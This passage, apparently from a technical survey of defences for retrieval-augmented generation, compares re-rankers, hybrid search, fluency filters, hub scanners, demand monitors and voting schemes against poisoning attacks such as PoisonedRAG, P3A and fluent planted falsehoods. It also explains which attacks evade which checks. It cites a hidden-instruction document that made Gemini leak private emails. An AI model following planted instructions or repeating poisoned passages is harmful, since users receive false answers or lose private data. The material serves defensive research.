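| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% | 91% | 24% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 93% | 1% |
| Plain falsehoods | 37.0% | 27.6% | 29% | 18% |
| P3A | 82.2% | 72.2% | 96% | 84% |

The last two columns measure survival directly, which a count of final answers can't do. CorruptRAG-AS, whose passages present the correct answer as outdated, fell to a 3.0% success rate. Even that may not be real success, because some responses contain the attacker's answer by chance. On MS MARCO, for example, the attacker's answer still appeared in 4.8% of responses after the re-ranker had removed every passage from one attack.

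Plain falsehoods had the lowest success rate without a re-ranker, but adding one reduced that rate by a smaller proportion than it did for the other older attacks. The re-ranker removed most of the text that relied on tricks to be retrieved, but found it harder to distinguish text that gave a wrong answer from a genuine passage.

Re-ranking also improved accuracy when there was no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4% with the MiniLM re-ranker and to 41.4% with ELECTRA, another. An operator may therefore want a re-ranker even if its protection is limited.

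Keeping the choice of re-ranker secret adds little protection. P3A passages made for MiniLM produced the attacker's answer for 72.8% of HotpotQA questions when MiniLM was the re-ranker, and for 65.8% when it was ELECTRA. P3A still succeeded for 58.6% of Natural Questions queries with one planted passage per question instead of five.

### Fluent planted documents

For each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries, Qian planted one fluent document in a collection of 361,000 passages. The table shows how often the document reached the top results and how often GPT-4 judged that the language model had endorsed its claim.

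| Pipeline | In the top ten | In the top five | Claim endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 84.6% | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| Vector search and re-ranker | 73.2% | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Vector and keyword search | 79.2% | 68.1% | 52.3% |
| Vector and keyword search and re-ranker | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.5% |

Larger re-rankers reduced the top-ten rate somewhat further, to between 68% and 69% without keyword search. An attacker who took the smallest re-ranker into account raised the rate from 73.2% to 79.4%, or from 67.3% to 71.6% if the system also used keyword search. Qian did not test an informed attacker against the larger re-rankers.

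These reductions are far smaller than those Nie and colleagues found, partly because Qian's documents resemble the relevant passages a re-ranker is trained to rank highly. They discuss the query's subject in ordinary prose, fluent enough to pass most fluency filters. The pipelines also differ, because Qian added no chunking and the planted documents were short enough to reach the re-ranker whole.

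The measures also differ, since Qian's headline figure counts documents in the top ten and Nie and colleagues count final answers, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Re-ranking reduced Qian's success rate on final answers by about a fifth, from 57.5% to 46.8%, whereas chunking and re-ranking together reduced PoisonedRAG's by 85%.

Comparing the same attack across studies gives a better idea of the pipeline's effect. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) also ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, planting one passage per question.

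| Test | What the researchers added | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A re-ranker that keeps 5 of 10 candidates | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | A re-ranker that keeps 5 of 100 candidates | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | Chunking and a re-ranker | 88.2% | 13.3% |

A re-ranker that keeps half its candidates removes a planted passage only if it ranks that passage in the bottom half. One that keeps five out of 100 removes any passage it ranks below fifth. The studies also used different language models, re-rankers and numbers of planted passages, so the table doesn't show the effect of each difference. But it suggests that an operator who re-ranks a short list of candidates shouldn't expect a reduction like the one Nie and colleagues reported.

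### Combining keyword and vector search

Keyword search usually ranks documents with a formula called BM25. A document scores higher when it contains more of the query's words, especially rare ones. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score, and the formula adjusts for the document's length. Hybrid search combines this ranking with the one from vector search.

A common way to combine them is reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack and colleagues proposed in 2009. It ignores the original scores and uses only each document's position in the two rankings:

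$$\text{fused score} = \frac{1}{60 + \text{vector rank}} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{keyword rank}}$$

The constant 60 is a conventional choice that keeps a single first place from deciding the result. Here is an invented example:

| Document | Vector rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, optimised text | 1 | 400 | 0.019 |
| Planted, copy of the query | 2 | 1 | 0.033 |
| Relevant document A | 5 | 3 | 0.031 |
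| Relevant document B | 20 | 10 | 0.027 |

The optimised text ranks first in vector search but contains few of the query's words. After the vector and keyword rankings are fused, any document in the top 47 of both ranks above it. The copy of the query ranks high in both, so it comes first in the fused ranking.

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a different combination, a weighted average of the two scores. It first rescales each set of scores to run from 0 to 1 for every query, because BM25 scores have no fixed maximum:

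$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the rescaled vector score, $\hat{b}$ is the rescaled keyword score and $\alpha$ is the weight of vector search. With $\alpha = 0.7$, a planted document with the highest vector score and the lowest keyword score gets a combined score of 0.70. A genuine document with a rescaled vector score of 0.8 and a rescaled keyword score of 0.6 gets 0.74 and ranks above it.

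Thornton ran 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security. Each attack planted a pair of documents optimised for vector similarity and succeeded if both entered the top five results. Of the 50 attacks, 19 (38%) succeeded against vector search alone, and none succeeded against hybrid search with $\alpha$ set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

The 0% result comes from only 50 attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs up to about 7%. The result also counts only attacks that got both documents of a pair into the top five. Under vector search, at least one document entered the top five in 72% of attacks, and a single document might still have done so under hybrid search. The 0% result is therefore little evidence that hybrid search stops attacks that need only one document.

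The result didn't extend to a second collection. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, all 25 attacks placed both documents in the top results with vector search and with hybrid search. Thornton still counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for most ordinary queries, which would make them easier to notice, but this only helps an operator who is watching for such documents.

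When attackers optimised for both kinds of search, all 25 attacks on the security collection placed both documents in the results. Thornton emphasises a lower success rate, 20% to 44%, which also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most ordinary queries. Thornton ran this test on a sample of only 2,000 documents. Smaller collections are easier to attack, so the better attack doesn't explain all of the rise from 0% to 100%.

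Thornton recommends an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less, but the results give little reason to prefer that range. The simpler attack failed at all three weights, and the attack on both kinds of search succeeded most often overall, at 44%, when $\alpha$ was 0.3. The study didn't test attacks that find their text without using gradients, or measure how the weights affect ordinary search quality.

Hybrid search is therefore most useful against optimised text that contains few of the query's words, and much less useful against text that copies them. Sung and colleagues' stress test used a hybrid ranking, and a few words from the query were often enough to manipulate it. Keyword search alone doesn't solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the vector retriever with BM25 and kept the re-ranker, P3A's success rate fell from 72.2% to 48.6% on Natural Questions, but only from 72.8% to 67.6%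 on HotpotQA.

### Re-rankers designed for defence

Some re-rankers check for signs of manipulation as well as relevance. Dahal and Xiong note that researchers usually evaluate defences by how many known attacks they stop, and argue that tests should also measure how a defence changes answers when there is no attack. The table compares three recent designs.

| Re-ranker | Signal | Attack success | Cost | Informed attacker |
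|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADA | Similarity between candidates | 55.7% to 3.0% (PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions) | 0.05 seconds per query | None in the main tests |
| ProGRank | Stability of the retriever's gradients | 75.6% to 0% (average of three attacks, Natural Questions) | 4.73 seconds per query, including the answer | Tried, with 1.6% to 3.4% success |
| CEG-RAG | Activity inside a cross-encoder | Reduced by 88.74% on average | A separately trained detector | None in the abstract |

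GRADA relies on the fact that genuine passages about a question tend to resemble one another, while planted text often resembles mainly the query. It links passages $i$ and $j$ with a weight of

$$w_{ij} = \max\big(\mathrm{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,q) + \mathrm{sim}(j,q)],\; 0\big)$$

where $\alpha$, usually 0.4 here, penalises passages that are very similar to the query. Zheng and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 between genuine passages and 0.35 between planted and genuine ones. Suppose that genuine passages have a similarity of 0.6 to the query and a planted one has 0.95. Two genuine passages then have a link of 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.34. For a planted and a genuine passage, the result is 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.55, which is negative, so there is no link.

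GRADA then ranks the passages much as Google's original PageRank algorithm ranked web pages. It repeatedly distributes 85% of each passage's score among the passages linked to it. With ten candidates, linked passages have an average score of 0.1, while a passage without links scores 0.015 and ranks at the bottom.

However, several planted passages could raise one another's scores. If two near-copies have a similarity of 1, their link is 1 − 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.24. Even if neither has any other link, each scores 0.1, the same as the average genuine passage. Zheng and colleagues planted only one passage per question, arguing that a system could merge near-copies first, and they acknowledge that GRADA weakens as the number of planted passages grows. Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) later tested GRADA in *ProGRank* with five PoisonedRAG passages per question planted among 50 genuine ones, and it still reduced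 the attack's judged success on Natural Questions from 65.3% to 6.1%.

GRADA's main drawback is lower accuracy on questions that combine facts from different articles. Those articles may have little in common, so a useful one can look as isolated as a planted one. Without an attack, the version in the table lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, from 64.3% to 50.0%, but raised it on Natural Questions from 58.6% to 62.0%. GRADA might also be less effective against documents like Qian's, which discuss the right subject and would probably resemble the genuine passages.

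ProGRank looks for text whose similarity to the query depends on a few fragile features. It scores each passage repeatedly, 20 times in the main test, while randomly hiding some of its tokens or switching off parts of the retriever. Each time, it calculates the gradient of the score with respect to a small set of the retriever's weights. If $g_r$ is the gradient in run $r$ of $R$, the consistency of the gradients is

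$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\left\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \|g_r\|^2}}$$

If two runs both have the gradient (1, 0), their consistency is 1. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the consistency is 0.71. ProGRank subtracts a penalty for low consistency and another for runs that differ sharply from the average. It applies both mainly to passages with high scores, since the others are unlikely to reach the top-k.

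In their comparison, Yin and colleagues found no successful attacks on any of three collections when a language model judged the answers. The success rate stayed between 1.6% and 3.4% when attackers designed their text to evade ProGRank. But the evidence for the zeros may be weak, because some published standard deviations fit ten questions better than the 80 set aside for this test. For example, an accuracy of 0.300 has a standard deviation of 0.483 with ten questions and 0.461 with 80. If an attack fails on all ten questions, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

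ProGRank also took about five times as long as GRADA in the same test, at 4.73 seconds per query compared with 0.90. Without an attack, it lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, but raised the share of exact matches on Natural Questions from 17.5% to 22.5%. All three attacks in the test used optimised text. A fluent false passage may not depend on fragile features, and Yin and colleagues do not claim that every planted passage does.

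*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, which detects planted text using the numbers a cross-encoder computes internally while it scores a passage. A detector trained on these numbers identifies whether a set of retrieved chunks contains planted text, and which chunks are responsible. The system then replaces the suspicious chunks before the language model answers. The detector caught more than 85% of poisoned sets, with very few false alarms, and located more than 88% of the planted chunks.

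A system that already has a cross-encoder computes these numbers anyway, so the extra time per query should be small, but the operator needs examples of planted text to train the detector. The published results cover only one poisoning attack, so the operator should also test the detector on kinds of planted text absent from its training data, including fluent falsehoods.

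## Screening new documents and monitoring retrieval

Re-ranking and hybrid search act on documents that are already in the index. An operator can also check documents before adding them, look for suspicious patterns in search results, and limit how much any one passage can change an answer.

### Checking the source

The earliest control is to decide whose documents to accept. An operator can index only known accounts and sites, or hold everything else for review. An attacker can't pass this check by improving a document's wording or the position of its vector. Pathak and Sharma suggest a narrower rule that lets only trusted sources add several documents whose vectors all lie close to the same point. They did not test it, and no published study appears to measure how many planted documents a source check stops.

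Wikis, forums and crawled web pages rarely offer a reliable way to tell who wrote a text. One person can register many accounts and upload a single document from each. A trusted channel can also carry a stranger's text, such as a customer review or an incoming email. Habler and colleagues cite a demonstration by Noma Security in which one shared Google Doc with hidden instructions made Google's Gemini search leak months of private emails and documents.

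Even an operator who can't reject unknown sources should store each document's source and date. Some later controls depend on this information. It also lets the operator find everything else from the same source after discovering a planted document.

### Fluency filters

A fluency filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the usual measure is perplexity:

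$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. The filter rejects texts with perplexity above a threshold, which the operator might set to reject 1% of ordinary documents.

Pathak and Sharma tested such a filter using GPT-2, an older language model. Text optimised with HotFlip had a median perplexity of about 32,000, and the filter caught all of it. Fluent planted text had a median of 33, compared with 41 for ordinary documents. The filter caught none of it, because a false sentence can be as predictable as a true one.

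Some optimised text may also pass a perplexity filter. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) added HotFlip text to irrelevant documents from Natural Questions. The documents' perplexity rose from 143 to 5,726 when they optimised the text against the retriever ANCE, but fell to 113 when they optimised it against a multilingual version of E5. The E5 attack was weak, reaching only 18% of queries, so a stronger one might have been easier to spot. Documents with a copy of the query had a perplexity of 119, and fluent paraphrases written to match the query had a perplexity of 74.

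The researchers also had a language model rewrite documents before retrieval. Rewriting worked against optimised text but not against copied queries or fluent paraphrases. Both methods can therefore remove much of the gibberish that optimisation produces, but an attacker who writes ordinary prose evades them.

### Counting matches before entry

An entry check examines a document's vector rather than its wording. It counts how many sample queries would return the document in their top-k and rejects the document if the count is too high. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, this count caught every planted hub in the main test, but also most natural hubs. The check runs before indexing, so a broad hub that it catches never appears in the results.

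A document aimed at one query can pass the screening check because it matches only the few sample queries close to its target. Pathak and Sharma tested the most direct case, a vector identical to the target query, and the check admitted it for 50.6% of 10,200 queries. The check admitted more of these vectors when the target was far from the average query (60.9%) than when it was near (38.4%), because an unusual query has fewer sample queries around it. A small shift was enough to get most of the rejected vectors admitted, and they typically kept a cosine of about 0.99 to the target.

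Several such documents can fill a whole result list. In the earlier test with ordinary sentences, ten planted documents did this, and all ten had passed the check. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the planted claim for 88% of target queries, and never did so without the planted documents.

The claim was a meaningless code presented as the correct answer, which made it easy to recognise but also unusual. Neither the model's prior knowledge nor any of the ten passages contradicted it. A claim that conflicts with the model's prior knowledge might succeed less often.

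### Checking documents as a group

An operator can also compare documents that arrive together. Pathak and Sharma first measured how similar the documents in a batch were to one another. This caught every attack that used near-identical documents, but missed attacks whose documents differed more. They then also counted the sample queries that documents in the batch had in common. With both checks, attackers who adjusted their documents still took 4.5 of the top ten places on average. Checking each document took about a tenth as long as adding it to the index.

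Stricter thresholds left attackers with their 4.5 places at every false-alarm rate up to 10%. Attackers lost those places only when the check flagged every legitimate batch about a single topic. Cutting the number of sample queries from 5,570 to 1,114 weakened the protection, and attackers took almost nine places.

Group checks also have to cover the whole group. Large systems often split an index across several servers. If each server checks only its own uploads and receives just one of the planted documents, none of them detects the group. A check that compares only recent uploads could also miss the group if the attacker uploads the documents over several weeks.

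### A limit on entry checks

Pathak and Sharma argue that no entry check of this kind can work, and support the argument with a mathematical bound. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If $A$ is the distribution of attack batches and $B$ the distribution of legitimate ones, then

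$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

The detection rate is the probability under $A$ that the check flags the batch, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of the same event under $B$. By definition, the two rates can't differ by more than the largest difference between any event's probabilities under $A$ and $B$.

With a 1% false-alarm rate, a check can detect at most 4% of attacks at a distance of 0.03 and at most 91% at a distance of 0.9. The bound therefore rules out effective entry checks only if attacks and legitimate uploads are almost indistinguishable. It applies to checks based on the new documents' vectors and the sample queries, but not to checks based on the documents' text, their source or real searches.

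To see how similar attack batches are to legitimate ones, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of examples, using every measurement from their entry checks and several others. They scored it by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack batch as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Legitimate batches | Classifier's score |
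|---|---|
| Real documents in their natural positions, including niche topics | 1.00 |
| Real topic batches that the researchers moved to positions like those of the attacks | 0.46 |

The classifier separated attacks from natural content perfectly and failed only when it had to tell attacks apart from batches whose vectors the researchers had moved. The researchers consider this the fair comparison, because a legitimate upload about a new niche subject could land in such a position. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on a mixture of legitimate batches, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved batches.

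That result depends on how many moved batches the mixture contains. If the classifier flagged almost none of the other batches, as its perfect score suggests, moved batches made up about a quarter of the mixture (1% divided by 3.8%). If fewer than 1% of legitimate uploads in a real system land in such positions, the operator could flag every batch that lands there, catch nearly all of these attacks and keep false alarms under 1%. Nobody appears to have measured this share in a real system.

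The gap between a classifier's detection and false-alarm rates can't exceed the total variation distance between two distributions, so a large gap proves that the distance is large. A small gap doesn't prove that the distance is small, because the classifier may have missed a difference. Pathak and Sharma have therefore shown that their own checks fail under plausible conditions, but not that every entry check must fail.

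### Scanning the index for hubs

An operator can search for hubs that are already in the index. Habler and colleagues built an open-source scanner, Adversarial Hubness Detector, that runs thousands of sample queries. It scores each document on how often and how highly it ranks, how many unrelated groups of queries return it, whether it still ranks after small changes to the queries, and whether it has near-duplicates.

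The scanner compares each document's frequency with the median, because a large hub distorts the mean. Suppose ten documents appear 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 500 times. The mean is 52.7 and the standard deviation is about 149, so the hub is only three standard deviations above the mean. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, is 1, so the hub is 497 median absolute deviations above the median.

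In two collections of about 5,000 images, the researchers planted ten hubs and reviewed the highest-scoring items. The top ten contained nine of the hubs, and the top 20 contained all ten. In a financial text collection of similar size, the top five were the five planted hubs. The researchers set the hubs' vectors directly.

A scan can miss hubs that target one topic when other documents are more popular. When the collection held 15 harmless broad hubs and ten planted topic hubs, none of the topic hubs made the top ten. A scan that used only queries about the targeted topic found all ten. An operator would need to repeat this scan for every topic an attacker might choose, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss documents that match very few queries.

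In a scan of a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs, 99.9% scored 5.0 or less, while the planted hubs in the smaller tests had scored 13 to 17. That gap may not carry over to a large collection. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, the average item appears 40 times in a collection of 5,000 but only 0.2 times in a collection of a million. Reviewing the top 0.2% would also mean reading 2,000 passages in the larger collection, compared with ten in the smaller one.

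### Splitting and masking documents

RAGPart and RAGMask, two methods by Pathmanathan and colleagues, are designed to stop a small part of a document from getting the whole document retrieved.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the vectors of different combinations of fragments. Five fragments in groups of three give ten combinations. The system searches each set of averages and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Suppose a planted document contains one fragment with a similarity of 0.9 to the query and four with 0.1. A combination that includes the strong fragment scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.37. A document whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks above it in all ten combinations.

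RAGMask takes a pool of retrieved candidates, hides a few tokens at a time in each, and measures its similarity to the query again. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes them. It then ranks the candidates by how similar their remaining text is to the query.

The researchers tested both methods with irrelevant documents that contained a copy of the query. The table shows how often searches of Natural Questions found a planted document, and how often they found a relevant one when there was no attack.

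| Retriever | Planted: no defence | Planted: RAGPart | Planted: RAGMask | Relevant: no defence | Relevant: RAGPart | Relevant: RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 3% | 4% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 68% | 0% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 73% | 0% | 9% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE-large | 63% | 2% | 4% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

Both methods removed nearly all the planted documents. They also reduced the fluent paraphrases from 70–91% to 3–8%. But they made ordinary search much worse, especially RAGPart. A relevant document may contain its answer in a single sentence, and both methods weaken that sentence just as they weaken planted text.

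The RAGMask figures for planted and relevant documents come from different mask lengths, so an operator may not get both results at once. In a financial collection, one setting reduced the rate for planted documents from 95% to 7% and the rate for relevant documents from 74% to 66%. A more lenient setting kept the rate for relevant documents at 73% but left the rate for planted documents at 28%.

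Both methods add overhead. RAGPart needs ten vectors per document in this example. If RAGMask hid ten tokens at a time, it would need 400 extra embeddings per query for 20 candidates of 200 tokens each.

Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may fail when the planted document is already about the question's subject. For example, a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin matches a question about France's capital without any added text.

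### Monitoring real demand

Once users start searching, the operator can see which queries return a new document. Pathak and Sharma built a monitor that looks for result lists full of recent, similar documents that few other queries return. A legitimate upload on a new subject should appear in results for different people's differently worded queries, while documents planted for one query mostly appear for that query.

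In a test on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads, the monitor detected every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the entry classifier detected only 4.2% of them at the same rate. The monitor also raised no alarm for the 714 ordinary queries that returned the legitimate uploads.

Those 714 queries average only about 2.4 per upload, so the difference between one query and many was small in this test. A new manual for a rarely used machine might attract a single query and look like an attack. The monitor also reviews recent searches periodically, so some users may read a planted answer before the monitor flags it.

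Pathak and Sharma list four ways in which an attacker could weaken the monitor:

- target a popular query and accept fewer of its top places
- spread the documents over several popular queries
- add them slowly, so that they no longer count as recent
- submit fake searches to make the documents appear to be in demand

They did not test any of these, so the 100% applies only to attackers who don't try to evade the monitor. An operator could make fake searches less effective by counting separate users instead of separate queries, although an attacker with many accounts could still get around this. The monitor needs a log of recent searches, which raises the same privacy concerns as a query bank.

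### Limiting one passage's influence on the answer

Some defences try to limit how much planted text can influence the answer once it reaches the language model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the model answers separately from each passage or small group of passages. One version then collects keywords from these answers, keeps those that appear often enough and prompts the model for a final answer based on them.

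Suppose a user asks for Leonessa's sister city and the system retrieves ten passages. Six lead to the answer "Gonesse", three don't help and a planted one leads to "Avignon". If a keyword needs three mentions to be kept, only "Gonesse" is kept. Each answer counts a keyword only once, so repeating "Avignon" within the planted passage doesn't raise its count.

This makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. If the other passages mention a keyword often enough, one planted passage can't remove it, nor can it add a keyword that is two mentions short. The researchers generated the answer for every remaining possibility and checked whether all were correct. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of questions, they proved that the answer would stay correct whatever a single planted passage among ten contained.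 In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. In a simple vote among ten passages, four planted ones would lose if the other six all supported the same answer, but five could produce a tie. Pathak and Sharma point out that their attack fills all ten places, which leaves no genuine majority.

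*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by generating a separate answer from each passage. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. The language model then receives the full text of those passages, which preserves more information than keywords alone.

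The researchers planted one passage, containing instructions to the language model, in the first or last of ten places. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini, as percentages of correct answers for Natural Questions and quality scores out of 100 for biographies.

| Method | Questions: no attack | Questions: first place | Questions: last place | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: first place | Biographies: last place |
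|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG's main theorem applies only when at most a fifth of the passages are planted, the contradiction check's error rate is within a set limit, and the number of passages is large. If the check were perfect, the method would tolerate any share of planted passages below half.

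For larger sets of passages, Shen and colleagues' method samples higher-ranked ones more often. With 50 passages and the weights in the main tests, the first five account for about 41% of the sampling and the last 20 for about 4%. The method was designed for web search engines, whose operators have spent decades making high ranks difficult to manipulate. In vector search, it could favour planted documents, which often come first when similarity alone decides the ranking. The method held up reasonably well when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the passages, but these were the lowest-ranked ones. Operators of vector search should base the weights on the reliability of each source instead of on similarity.

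*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings instead of answers. It forms every possible group of, say, three passages, finds the group closest to most of the others, and gives the language model a weighted average of that group's embeddings. The idea is that most groups contain no planted passage and therefore lie close together.

For $K$ passages with $\varepsilon$ planted ones and groups of $n$, clean groups are in the majority when

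$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Eight passages can form 56 groups of three. One planted passage leaves 35 clean groups, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The stated share of planted passages in the main tests is 20%, which for eight passages rounds down to one. In that setting, with the language model Mistral-7B and Natural Questions, PRA-RAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%.

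PRA-RAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far the averaged vector can move but doesn't ensure that the answer stays the same. In the same test the limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which is large enough to allow a very different meaning. The proof that the method selects clean passages also assumes that groups with a planted passage lie clearly apart from clean ones. That might not hold if the planted passage is fluent, false and about the right subject.

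Answering from each passage separately is slow. Tan and colleagues measured about 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG and six for PRA-RAG with eight passages. With 12 passages, PRA-RAG took over 18 seconds when it compared every group and about 12 when it compared a random sample.

All three methods work better when the collection contains many documents with the right answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this helps even without a special defence. When they added more correct passages to Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%, and a CorruptRAG variant's fell from 88% to 50%. In the same benchmark, defences that try to detect planted text made little difference to most attacks. An operator can't add correct passages for every question, but can add them for the subjects where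 a false answer would cause the most harm.
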